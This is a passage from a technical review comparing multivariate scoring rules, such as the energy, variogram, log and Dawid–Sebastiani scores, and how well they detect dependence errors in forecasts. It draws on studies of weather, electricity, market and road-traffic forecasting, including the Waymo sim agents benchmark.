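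Errors in the correlation barely changed the score. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.4, the score rose by less than 2%. It rose most, by only about 7%, when perfectly correlated variables were forecast as independent.

This ceiling can be calculated exactly. If n variables are copies of a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, two draws from the true distribution differ by the same amount in every variable. The distance between them is √n times that amount, and the expected score of the true forecast works out as

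σ √(n/π)

For two variables this is 0.798σ. The forecast that treats them as independent has an expected score of 0.857σ, which is 7.4% higher. The maximum increase grows with the number of variables but never reaches 15%. This limit applies only to normal distributions. In the ten-step example, the independent forecast's energy score is 30% higher than the clustered forecast's.

Scheuerer and Hamill reached a similar conclusion in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, finding the variogram score distinctly better at detecting wrong correlations. According to *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021), they simulated 5 or 15 variables with normal or Poisson distributions and compared the average scores of right and wrong forecasts. Only the variogram score with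 power p = ½ had no ranking problems. With Poisson counts, every other score could rank a wrong forecast first. Proper scores can't do this in expectation, so these errors must come from using finite samples.

### Whether the change is detectable

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk reran Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 outcomes and again found that the energy score changed by only a small percentage. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast used 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. Ziel and Berk argue, however, that these percentages are the wrong evidence for comparing the scores.

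A percentage depends on the baseline as well as on the difference. Adding 1 to every energy score would leave all comparisons between forecasters unchanged, but in the ten-step example it would shrink the gap from 30% to 4%. Ziel and Berk therefore use the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the difference with its own noise. It works as follows:

1. For each outcome, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's.
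2. Compute the mean Δ̄ and the standard deviation s of these differences.
3. With N outcomes, calculate t = √N · Δ̄ / s.

If the forecasters are equally good on average and the outcomes are independent, t roughly follows a standard normal distribution when N is large, so it exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. When forecasts cover overlapping periods, the score differences are correlated, and the standard error must account for that correlation.

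The energy score did well on this test. When the true correlation was zero, its t reached 4 once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is equivalent to the log score for normal data, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score with p = 1.

Ziel and Berk adapted Scheuerer and Hamill's study to two normal variables with a correlation of 0.71. They introduced six errors in the means, variances and correlation, each sized to worsen the log score by 0.35 nats. With 256 outcomes, the energy score detected all six, with average t values between 3 and 8. The Dawid–Sebastiani score was more powerful, with values between 5 and 9. The variogram score detected errors in variance and correlation but not shifts in the mean.

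Their third experiment is closer to an agent that breaks a rule exactly once per run, at an unpredictable step. Three normal variables represent electricity use at 6:00, 7:00 and 8:00, and a shower adds a peak of 5 to one of them at random. One of the wrong forecasts has the right marginals but gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak, so it predicts no shower in 30% of cases and three showers in 4%. With 32 outcomes, the energy score distinguished the truth from all seven wrong forecasts, with average t values between 4 and 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to detect at least one wrong forecast, and the CRPS could not detect the one with independent peaks.

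The energy score needed many rollouts to do this. For three of the wrong forecasts, its t-statistic levelled off only at about 1,024 rollouts, and for the one with the right marginals, even 16,384 may have been too few. The variogram score gave nearly stable results with 16 or 32 rollouts. Ziel and Berk compared each rollout only with the next one to save time, so an evaluator who compares all pairs should need somewhat fewer rollouts.

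Percentage changes in a score can be misleading. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, their own marginal-copula score rose by 12% and the energy score by 5%, but the marginal-copula score had lower t values because its differences were noisier.

### Three measures, three rankings

The ten-step example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose violations cluster, and an evaluator compares the independent forecast with the clustered one.

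| Score | Rise in average score | Episodes in which the independent forecast scores better | Approximate t after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 900% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Brier score for at least one violation | 260% | 5% | 8.1 |
| Energy score | 30% | 5% | 9.9 |

Ranking the scores by percentage gives the exact reverse of ranking them by t. The log score's t is low because its differences vary widely, from 0.46 nats on a clean episode to 27 on a bad one. But all the differences favour the clustered forecast, and an evaluator who multiplied the likelihood ratios would reach a firm conclusion sooner than one who used the Diebold–Mariano test.

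The test is also unreliable when violations are rare and there are few episodes. A set of ten episodes contains no violations about 60% of the time. The ten differences are then identical, so s is zero and t is undefined.

Whether to use size or detectability depends on the evaluator's purpose. To find out whether one forecaster's dependence structure is wrong, the evaluator needs detectability, and Ziel and Berk are right that a 2% change can be enough. But when forecasters have different faults, the size of each penalty decides who wins. For two perfectly correlated normal variables, ignoring the correlation costs as much on the energy score as getting both means wrong by 0.38 standard deviations. A forecaster with slightly better means can therefore beat one with much better dependence, however many outcomes there are. On this point, Pinson and Tastu's warning stands. (It is the size of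 one penalty against another that matters here, not the percentage of the baseline.)

*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) describes the energy score's sensitivity to wrong correlations as still under discussion and adds a variogram score. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) reports the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores together, on the grounds that every multivariate score is insensitive to some kinds of error.

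### Models fitted to market data

Alexander and colleagues wanted a more realistic true distribution than a normal with round parameters. They fitted eight models to each of three datasets, each containing eight daily series of exchange rates, US interest rates or commodity indices. Once a quarter, they treated each model in turn as the truth and drew 5,000 outcomes for the next day from it. They then used the energy score and three variogram scores to compare that model's forecast with those of the other seven.

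The variogram score with p = 2 produced the largest relative differences. On average, the eight forecasts scored 78 times as high as the true one, compared with 1.23 times on the energy score. But it was also the least reliable score. When the true model was DCC-GARCH, whose correlations change from day to day, it gave a wrong forecast the better score on 50–54% of single outcomes. It sometimes ranked a wrong model first even when averaged over 5,000 outcomes. A few enormous scores had inflated the average, so a large relative difference is no evidence of a reliable ranking.

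Alexander and colleagues recommend p = ½, which erred on 31–32% of outcomes in the same test, compared with 39–42% for both the energy score and p = 1. Most of this advantage has little to do with dependence. It is greatest against two models whose forecasts are much narrower than the others'. On exchange rates, p = ½ ranked these two models above the true distribution 16–18% of the time, while the energy score did so 41–42% of the time.

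The study's cleanest test of dependence compares the true model with one that has the same kind of marginals but holds the correlations constant. In this comparison, all four scores erred on between 39% and 47% of outcomes in every dataset, and none was clearly better than the others. With error rates this high on single outcomes, a reliable ranking is still possible but requires many outcomes.

The choice of p explains part of the disagreement with Ziel and Berk, who tested only p = 1.

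### Nineteen planted errors

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study. It covers 19 kinds of deliberate error: eleven in the marginals, six in the correlations, and two in the number of peaks, where the true distribution has two and the forecast has one, or the reverse. The number of variables ranges from 16 to 4,096.

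To make the errors comparable, they adjusted the size of each until the log score detected it 80% of the time (a power of 0.8), with 30 outcomes and a 5% false alarm rate. They then tested other scores on the same errors. A score with a power of 0.8 is as good as the log score, and one with a power of 0.05 is no better than chance.

The calculation uses the same ratio as the Diebold–Mariano test. If μ is the expected difference between the wrong and the true forecast's scores, σ its standard deviation and n the number of outcomes, then

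power = Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Marcotte and colleagues estimated μ and σ from 1,000 trials, drawing new forecast samples in each, so the noise from using few samples counts against a score.

The table gives each score's power at the best number of samples, averaged over the different numbers of variables. It shows both results when the team introduced an error in two directions.

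| Planted error | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every variable | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong standard deviation for every variable | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.31, 0.64 |
| Skewness missed | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Equal correlations between all variables missed | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Equal correlations wrongly added | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
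| Correlations within separate pairs missed | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Two humps forecast as one | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The averaged CRPS contains no information about correlations, so its true power to detect errors in them is 0.05. The table probably shows 0.08 because it reports the best of many noisy estimates. Other figures near 0.1 may therefore be almost no evidence that a score can detect an error.

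None of the substitutes detects errors in correlations nearly as well as the log score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best among them, but the variables in this test are normal, which suits it. It fails on the two-humped distributions, where the forecast has the same means and covariances as the true distribution. The variogram score detects some errors that the CRPS and the energy score miss, and they detect some that it misses, so Marcotte and colleagues suggest learning combinations of scores.

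These low powers are for small errors. Adding variables makes an error easier to detect with the log score, so the team had to shrink the planted correlation from 0.21 with 16 variables to 0.0012 with 4,096. They also tried larger errors, with 16 variables, 30 outcomes and 4,096 samples, and every score except the CRPS reached a power of essentially 1 as the missing correlation grew. The energy score needed a larger missing correlation to reach that power than the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, and it was clearly less reliable than both at correlations up to 0.4.

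This largely reconciles the study with Ziel and Berk's. Their energy score reached a t of 4 when the forecast gave independent variables a correlation of 0.4, but that took 512 outcomes. With 30, the same error would give a t of about 0.97 and a power of about 25%. The log score's power would be only slightly higher, at 29%, because an error of this size in the correlation between just two variables is hard for any score to detect with so few outcomes. The energy score has much less power than the log score only when there are many variables.

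### Outcomes, samples and variables

More outcomes always increase a score's power to detect an error, provided the score responds to that error. A score with a power of 0.25 at 30 outcomes needs about 200 outcomes to reach 0.8 by the formula above, and a score with a power of 0.51 at 30 outcomes needs about 67. Marcotte and colleagues found that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as well as the log score does.

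Additional forecast samples reduce noise only up to a point, because the outcomes themselves are random. For errors in the mean, the CRPS and the energy score matched the log score with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 20%, and matching the log score would have taken about 300 outcomes. For missing correlations, the energy score had a power of at least 50% only with 16 variables and 8,192 or more samples. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 80% only with 32 variables and 16,384 samples.

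Published comparisons of forecasting models rarely meet these conditions. Marcotte and colleagues list six standard datasets with 240 to 60,000 variables, on which researchers usually test models using 5 to 57 outcomes and 100 to 1,000 samples. The electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but a typical evaluation uses only seven. Agent evaluators could easily have too few outcomes as well, because each step of a run adds at least one variable while the whole run adds only one outcome.

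### Solar power

Marcotte and colleagues also tested the scores on a realistic decision. The operator of a network of solar plants must choose which plants to keep running and how much electricity to promise for each period, and pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. They fitted a forecasting model called TACTiS to real production data and treated the model's distribution as the true one. Each outcome covers 12 hours in ten-minute steps and contains 9,864 values. The test used 30 outcomes and 100 samples.

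They planted three errors, each of which lowers the operator's profit. The last three columns give the power of each score.

| Planted error | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The log score detected all three errors with a power of essentially 1, but every substitute missed at least one. Both joint scores missed the error that caused the operator the largest loss. An evaluator who relied on those two scores and dropped the CRPS because it ignores dependence would have missed that error.

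The figures are rough. The main text gives 0.75 to 0.85 for the multiplied values, but the appendix gives 0.30 to 0.37. The team also used the same 100 samples as both outcomes and forecasts, which they say biases the estimates upwards. On two other datasets, of air pollution and electricity use, the energy score detected the removal of correlations only about a third of the time. The variogram score's power was 0.30 and 0.71, and the CRPS again did no better than chance.

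### Does a low CRPS with a high energy score reveal wrong dependence?

When a forecast has a low CRPS, its marginals are good, so a high energy score must come from the dependence, but an evaluator needs a better forecast for comparison to tell that the energy score is high. In the ten-step example, the clustered and independent forecasts have the same average CRPS, and the independent one has the higher energy score. Its score of 0.195 is recognizably high only when compared with the 0.150 of a better forecast, which an evaluator may not have.

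The inference can fail even when there is another forecast to compare against. Suppose two steps of a run each take 10 minutes. One forecaster predicts 12 and 10 minutes with certainty, and the other predicts 11 and 11. Both have an average CRPS of 1 minute, but their energy scores are 2 and 1.41, a difference of 41%, even though neither forecast includes any dependence between the steps that could be wrong. The energy score squares the errors before adding them, so it penalises one large error more than two small ones. This effect can exceed the 15% that ignoring a perfect correlation can add to the energy score under a normal distribution.

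The opposite mistake, concluding from similar energy scores that the dependence is right, is at least as likely. The energy score has a power of around 0.25 against missing correlations, so it often fails to detect them.

The figures in an example from Ziel and Berk are doubtful, although they appear to support the advice. Ziel and Berk forecast monthly airline passenger numbers a year ahead, then changed the forecast so that the months moved perfectly together while each month's distribution stayed the same. The CRPS rose from 28.28 to 28.32 and the energy score from 120.8 to 197.3. They also replaced each month's value with its position within that month's distribution and reported an energy score of 0.304 for the altered forecast, scaled for the number of months, which is impossible. No forecast can score above 0.242 on that scale, because the average distance from forecast to outcome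 is at most 0.408 and the amount subtracted for spread is at least 0.167.

The likely cause is a shortcut that compares each rollout only with the next. If the perfectly dependent rollouts were stored in order of size, neighbours would be almost identical and the forecast would get almost no credit for its spread. The energy score of 197.3 would be too high for the same reason. Shuffling the rollouts before using the shortcut would avoid this problem.

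A sounder check changes only the dependence. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) keeps each variable's forecast variance, replaces the learned correlations with zeros or with fixed values from past data, and rescores the forecasts with the log, energy and variogram scores. With rollouts, an evaluator can shuffle the values at each step across the rollouts for an episode. This leaves the CRPS unchanged, so any change in the energy score comes from the dependence. A Diebold–Mariano test can show whether that change exceeds the noise. If the score clearly rises after shuffling, the forecast dependence was better than none, but it could still be far from the true dependence.

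## Evidence from weather, energy and market forecasts

When the true distribution is unknown, an evaluator can still score two forecasters on the same outcomes and test whether the gap between their scores exceeds the noise. But the scores don't show how far the better forecaster is from the true distribution, and the gap combines differences in the forecasters' marginals and dependence.

In a small market study, the energy score and the variogram score ranked two forecasters in opposite orders. Vercellino (2026), in *WIRED*, forecast the German, Swiss, French and British stock indices jointly, from eight start dates and for 1, 5 and 20 days ahead. One forecaster resampled past moves of each index separately, as if the indices were unrelated. Another mixed eight simple models for each index and linked the indices through correlations estimated from past data. The unlinked forecaster had the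 better average energy score (0.0320 against 0.0357, where lower is better), although the indices tend to move together. The linked forecaster had the better variogram score (0.0132 against 0.0217). The rankings differ because the unlinked forecaster had better marginals, the linked one had better dependence, and the two scores weigh these differently.

An evaluator can attribute a gap in scores to dependence only by holding the marginals fixed. When Vercellino added correlations to the resampled forecasts, the CRPS barely changed, the energy score fell by 3% and the variogram score fell by 41%.

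### Shuffling the dependence

The shuffling check from the previous section makes this kind of comparison for any set of numerical rollouts. It permutes the values at each step separately among an episode's rollouts. In the ten-step example, this turns the clustered forecast into the independent one, which has worse energy and variogram scores if violations really cluster.

The test can't expose a forecaster who wrongly treats the steps as independent, because shuffling then changes nothing on average. Sorting can. The evaluator gives the lowest value at every step to the first rollout, the next lowest to the second, and so on, which makes the steps as dependent as the marginals allow. Sorting the independent forecast lines up its violations and produces the clustered forecast, so its score improves. If the marginals are about right and either the shuffled or the sorted version beats the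 original, the original dependence is wrong. (With poor marginals, one error can compensate for another.)

Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, used rearrangement to repair forecasts as well as to test them. The data were 50 weather-model runs forecasting wind speed at 129 German stations and temperature at 69, two days ahead. Correcting each station's forecast separately lowered the CRPS by about 13% for wind and 12% for temperature, but did not determine which value at one station belongs with which value at another. Lakatos started from an order found in past observations and tried 50,000 swaps, each between two values at a randomly chosen station, keeping each one only if it improved a mix of the energy and variogram scores on past days.

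The strongest existing method takes the order of its values from past days whose weather fits the current forecast. From April to December 2016, the new method improved on it by 1.08–2.02% in energy score and 5.45–7.97% in variogram score. Both methods arrange the same 50 values at each station, so the gains come only from how they model dependence. Even the 1% gains were much larger than the noise, because errors in the marginals affect both forecasts and largely cancel when the scores are subtracted.

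For wind, the variogram score was also more sensitive than the energy score by the Diebold–Mariano test, with t values of about 50–56 compared with 13–29. The energy score was more sensitive in a third test, which covered wind and temperature together at 24 stations. There, the variant with the largest spatial gains improved the energy score by 3.98% (t = 48) and the variogram score by 3.69% (t = 18). Lakatos also optimised the same two scores used for the evaluation, and other checks were less favourable. For wind, the older method still had the flattest average-rank histogram.

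Lakatos also compared the optimised order with random orders on the wind forecasts. The optimised order was 1.11% better in energy score and 7.60% better in variogram score. It beat the strongest existing method by 7.82% in variogram score, so that method, which copies dependence from past days, did about as well on this score as random ordering. Yet a baseline that the paper describes as independent had a variogram score 27% worse than that method's. This is probably because the baseline left the values at each station in order of size, which makes all stations move together. An evaluator who wants an independent baseline should therefore shuffle the values explicitly.

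### When shuffling changes the diagnosis

In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates samples from random noise, to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They drew 500 samples for each of 184 start dates, at 2 to 12 weeks ahead, and compared them with random draws from the same calendar week in past years. At every lead time, the model had a better CRPS but a worse variogram score than the historical draws. They conclude that the model's joint structure is worse than that of the historical draws.

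Their shuffle makes this less clear. It barely affected the model's energy score but made its variogram score much worse, and it worsened the historical draws' score by less. The model's dependence was therefore useful, and without any dependence in either forecast, the model trails the historical draws by even more. So wrong dependence can't be the whole explanation, and the marginals probably contribute. A good CRPS doesn't rule this out, because the variogram score responds to different features of the marginals, such as how far apart the forecast puts two stations.

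More training data may not solve the problem. Howard and Barnes increased the training data from the equivalent of 0.7 years to 170 years on a simplified simulated atmosphere. The model's CRPS for ten-day forecasts kept improving relative to the historical draws, but its variogram score stayed about level with theirs.

### Swapping correlations between forecasts

In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo examined what their model had learned about dependence by swapping correlation matrices between forecasts while keeping every mean and variance unchanged. The model forecasts temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at 96 Korean stations, 1 to 48 hours ahead, as a joint normal distribution. The correlations are between variables at one place and time, so the study doesn't test dependence between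 successive hours.

| Replacement for the learned correlations | What the comparison isolates | Rise in log score (nats per station) |
|---|---|---|
| No correlations | The value of having any dependence | 2.3–4.6 |
| One fixed matrix per lead time, from training data | The value of adapting correlations to each forecast | 0.38–1.46 |
| The matrix of another station at the same time | What is specific to the station | 0.57–7.9 |
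| The matrix of another date at the same station | What is specific to the date | 0.05–0.35 |

Adapting the correlations helps mostly because stations differ from one another, and the date matters much less. In the worst case, using another station's correlations did more harm than using none. The energy score barely changed in these comparisons, rising by less than 1% when Yi and Seo removed the correlations entirely.

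The team also tested on electricity data from the Texas grid, where expressing the variables in different coordinates improved the log score by 0.34–0.42 nats. The retrained models had different means and variances as well as different correlations, so the gain is not a measure of dependence.

Similar swaps could test a forecaster of agents. If its rollouts consist of numbers, such as the minutes spent on each step, an evaluator can rearrange one task's numbers among its rollouts to match the rank order in another task's rollouts. If this doesn't worsen the score, the forecaster may capture a general tendency for slow steps to occur together, but not which tasks show it.

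*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) offers another way to locate an error. It computes one variogram score from pairs of variables at the same time and another from pairs of times for the same variable. With several agents, the same split would separate dependence between agents from dependence over time.

### Equal forecasts or a weak test?

Vercellino's market study also compares two ways of modeling dependence: a static model that estimates one correlation matrix from all past data, and a rolling model that uses only a recent window. The static model had an energy score of 0.03572 and a variogram score of 0.01322, compared with 0.03589 and 0.01365 for the rolling model. The same mixture of models with no dependence had scores of 0.03701 and 0.02472.

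The static and rolling forecasts could be equally good, or there could be too little data to tell them apart. The published standard deviations aren't enough to determine which. They are about as large as the average scores, but much of that variation comes from differences between calm and turbulent markets, or between short and long horizons, which affect both models alike. A proper comparison requires knowing how much the difference between the two models' scores varies, which Vercellino reports only for simulated data.

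In 360 simulated cases, Vercellino compared several models with one whose correlations adapt to market stress. Compared with the adaptive model's variogram score, the static model's was worse by 0.00006 ± 0.00004, the rolling model's was better by 0.00001 ± 0.00005, and that of the model without dependence was worse by 0.00186 ± 0.00030. The static and rolling models are nearly equal on average, and the test was strong enough to show it. But two of the four simulated markets have constant correlations or none, which suits the static model, so the average could hide an advantage for the rolling model in the other two.

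If the score differences for the real indices are as noisy as in the simulations, and the three horizons from one start date count as a single observation, eight start dates give a margin of error of roughly 0.0003. That is nearly as large as the observed gap of 0.0004, so the study is too small to show which kind of dependence is best. The forecasts may be equally good, or the test may be too weak to separate them. Removing the dependence raised the variogram score by 0.0115, more than thirty times the margin of error, so the study does show that dependence matters.

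### Scoring quantities computed from the whole path

The other method that works for any trajectory forecast is to score one quantity computed from the whole path. Weather forecasters do this routinely. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) applies the CRPS to wind speed, which depends on two forecast components, and to averages and maxima over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across.

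Comparing forecasts with and without correlations shows which questions depend on them. When Yi and Seo removed the correlations, the forecast standard deviation of the difference between the two pressures became 9 times as large at one hour ahead and 32 times as large at 48 hours. The effect on wind chill, which combines temperature and wind speed, was far smaller. The variance of its PIT values changed by about 7% of the ideal variance at one hour and by only 0.2% at 48 hours. For a rare combination of heat and dry air, with a frequency of about 0.5%, the learned correlations made the forecast slightly worse. From 6 hours onwards, the Brier score was 2.8–4.2% lower without them. A large gain in log score therefore does not guarantee a better forecast for the event that matters.

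*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 94 forecasting tasks built around quantities that depend on the whole path. Besides the energy and variogram scores, it applies the CRPS to the path's total, its maximum, and the time at which it first crosses a threshold. Many leading forecasting models supply only marginals, meaning a separate distribution for each time step. The team constructed paths from these marginals in two ways, by independent draws and by the equivalent of sorting, and used whichever scored better. TimesFM-3, a marginal model, beat the larger version of the team's own path model on marginal skill, by 0.490 to 0.474 (higher is better), but the path model led on the path scores, by 0.546 to 0.487.

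Better marginals probably don't explain that lead. But the two completions assume extremes of dependence, and a moderate dependence might have narrowed the gap. The completed paths also can't go beyond the marginal model's outermost quantile, which is a disadvantage when forecasting a maximum.

For an agent, the first-crossing time corresponds to the step of the first violation. In the ten-step example, if violations cluster and clean episodes are given the value 11, the expected CRPS is 0.475 for the clustered forecast and 0.953 for the independent one, about twice as high. For the number of violations, the independent forecast's score was only 30% higher. Timing separates the forecasts better because the independent forecast assigns probability to first violations throughout the run, but they occur only at step one or never.

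Profit is another quantity one can compute from a path. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* considers a producer who must choose when to sell one megawatt-hour for each hour of delivery, and compares trading strategies with a "crystal ball" that knows the prices in advance. Such a test doesn't always involve dependence. A producer who fixes the time of sale beforehand and wants the highest expected profit needs only the expected price at each time. Dependence matters if the strategy reacts to prices along the way, or relies on a band meant to contain the whole price path. (The solar-power simulation did involve dependence, since the operator's fines depended on total output.)

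### What the signature kernel score ranked differently

Scoring chosen quantities can miss errors in anything the evaluator didn't think of. The signature kernel score covers the whole path. Dodson and Dutta tried it on 15-day global weather forecasts, using a tenth of the start dates in 2020. They compared the AI model FuXi with the average of the European weather centre's ensemble. NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, was compared with the full ensemble.

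The new signature score mostly agreed with the older scores. The clearest exception was FuXi's wind speed near the surface outside the tropics. At later lead times, FuXi did worse than the European average on squared error and on correlation with the observed anomalies, but better on the signature score for longer paths. Dodson and Dutta infer that FuXi's winds develop more realistically even though the individual values are less accurate.

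The comparison doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. An average of many runs is smoother than real weather, which helps it on squared error and may hurt it on a measure of path shape. FuXi also supplied only a single path here, so the result doesn't test the dependence in a probabilistic forecast. The older scores at day ten use only that day, whereas a ten-day path also includes the nine days before it. Dodson and Dutta use this difference to explain why, in the other comparison, the leader at one northern pressure level changed under the CRPS but not under the signature score. Shuffling NeuralGCM's ensemble members from one time to the next would show how much of its signature score comes from dependence across time.

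They left out rainfall because its many zeros can make most of the signature's terms zero too, and handling such signatures takes a lot of extra computation. A record of an agent's violations is also almost all zeros, so it could cause the same problem.

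## Evidence from forecasts of road traffic

Drivers and pedestrians react to one another, so a traffic forecast has to capture dependence between agents (here, road users) as well as over time. Researchers have scored forecasts of interacting agents for years, but their most common measure is not a proper score. The leading benchmark for traffic simulators detects only some kinds of dependence.

### Displacement errors

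The usual measures compare a predicted path with the recorded one. The average displacement error, or ADE, is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over the time steps. The final displacement error, or FDE, is the distance at the last step. If a three-step forecast is off by 1, 2 and 6 metres, the ADE is 3 metres and the FDE is 6 metres.

A car approaching a junction has several plausible paths, so a forecaster limited to one guess will often be wrong even when the guess is reasonable. Researchers therefore accept K guesses and score only the closest. They call the resulting scores minADE and minFDE, or often just ADE and FDE.

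Suppose a car goes straight 95% of the time and turns 5% of the time. A forecaster who submits one guess for each path has a best-of-2 error of zero whatever the car does. The error is still zero if they swap the probabilities and label the turn 95% likely, because the measure ignores the probabilities.

If the guesses are random draws from the forecast, the measure can favour a forecast that is too spread out. With 20 draws, an honest forecaster has no turn among the guesses 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and is then 20 metres off if the car turns. Their expected error is 0.05 × 0.36 × 20, or 0.36 metres. A forecaster who wrongly gives the turn a 50% chance will almost certainly have both paths among the guesses, so their expected error is 0.02 millimetres. The energy score ranks the two correctly, giving the honest forecaster 0.95 metres and the other 5 metres.

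The best forecast to submit depends on K. If the car goes straight with probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected error is proportional to

p(1 − q)ᴷ + (1 − p)qᴷ

With one guess, this is smallest when the forecaster always says "straight". With two, the best q happens to be the true probability, 95%. With 20, the best q is 54%.

*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* analyses the same problem for models of how one car follows another. Researchers sometimes tune these models by best-of-N, which means running the simulator N times and keeping the closest run. For normal distributions with the right mean, the best-scoring spread tends to √(1 + 2/T) times the true spread as N grows, where T is the number of recorded values. This limit is 73% too wide for a single value and 0.08% too wide for 1,200, but long trajectories never get near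 it. If the noise is independent at each of 1,200 steps, adding noise almost always takes a run further from the recorded path, and with 2,000 runs the best-scoring spread is about a tenth of the true one. Best-of-N can therefore favour too little spread as well as too much, and the spread it favours changes with the number of runs, which should affect only the precision of the estimate.

The paper recommends the energy score for simulators that supply only samples. In a test on repeated drives by 11 people, tuning with this score predicted new drives better than the other simulation-based methods did, although the predicted ranges were still too narrow. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) also uses the energy score, but restarts the simulation from real positions for each ten-second window, so the score can't detect errors in dependence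 over longer periods.

### Picking the best guess for each agent separately

With several agents, best-of-K can also give a perfect score to futures that could not happen, because the standard measure uses the closest guess for each agent separately. Suppose two friends walking side by side will either both turn left or both turn right. A forecaster submits two futures, one in which the first friend turns left and the second turns right, and one in which they do the reverse. Neither future could happen, but each friend's correct path appears in one of them, so the measured error is zero.

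Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, argued for joint errors instead. Let dₙₖ be the average distance between agent n's true path and its path in future k. For N agents, the two measures are

ADE = (1/N) ∑ₙ minₖ dₙₖ

JADE = minₖ (1/N) ∑ₙ dₙₖ

The joint version first averages the error over the agents and then picks one future for all of them. In each future in the example, one friend's path is wrong, so the joint error is half the distance between the left and right paths.

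The team re-evaluated seven existing methods on recordings of pedestrians, with K = 20, and found that joint errors were often about twice the standard ones. MemoNet had the lowest standard error, 0.219 metres, but ranked third on joint error, with 0.428 metres. The gap was widest in crowds. MemoNet's error rose from 0.244 to 0.686 metres in the busiest scene, which had about 26 people, and from 0.410 to 0.499 metres in the quietest, which had 1.4 people on average.

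This gap does not measure how badly a method models the dependence between people. The joint error can never be lower than the standard one, and even a perfect forecaster's gap would usually grow with the size of the crowd, because 20 futures can't cover all the combinations of what 26 people might do. Comparing methods on the joint error is more informative, though the joint error is a best-of-K measure and so still not a proper score.

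Weng and colleagues also added a joint error term to the training of AgentFormer, one of the leading models. Its joint error fell by 7%, from 0.384 to 0.357 metres, while its standard error rose by 5%. The share of simulated pedestrians who came within 20 centimetres of another pedestrian fell by 16%, to about 5%, which was still ten times the real rate. They take this as evidence that joint training teaches a model to avoid collisions. The results from their second model weaken that evidence, because the same change lowered its joint error by 4% but raised its collision rate from 7.7% to 8.8%.

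Joint error measures have since become more common. A survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, includes them among the current measures for several agents, along with collision rates and the score from the Waymo challenge.

### How the Waymo challenge works

The self-driving car company Waymo set up a public benchmark for simulated road users, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Each recorded scene has only one real future, but a simulator can produce as many as the evaluator wants. The benchmark therefore estimates how likely the real future was under the simulator:

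1. The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It generates 32 rollouts of the next 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 agents.
2. The evaluator computes features of motion, interaction and map use for each scored agent, in the rollouts and in the recording.
3. For each agent and feature, the evaluator pools the values from all rollouts and time steps, up to 32 × 80 = 2,560 of them, into a histogram. A small amount added to every bin prevents probabilities of zero.
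4. The evaluator looks up the probability of the recorded value at each step, averages the logarithms over time and takes the exponential of the result.
5. The evaluator averages over agents and scenes, and adds up the features with fixed weights. Higher totals are better.

Collisions and leaving the road work differently. Each rollout has a single yes-or-no value, which is "yes" if the event happened at any time.

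Waymo's *Sim Agents* page gives the current version of the metric, from 2025. Waymo added a tenth feature, running a red light, and now computes time to collision only for vehicles. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the weights.

| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
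| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 |
| | Distance to nearest object, time to collision | 0.10 each |
| Map use | Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| | Distance to road edge, running a red light | 0.05 each |

Waymo's page seems to describe a separate histogram for each time step, which would be a different measure. Montali and colleagues describe pooling over time, and their results support that description. When they submitted 32 copies of the real future, the copies scored only 0.56 for speed, but would have scored close to 1 with separate histograms. They chose pooling so that a simulated driver who brakes slightly earlier or later than the real one does not lose points.

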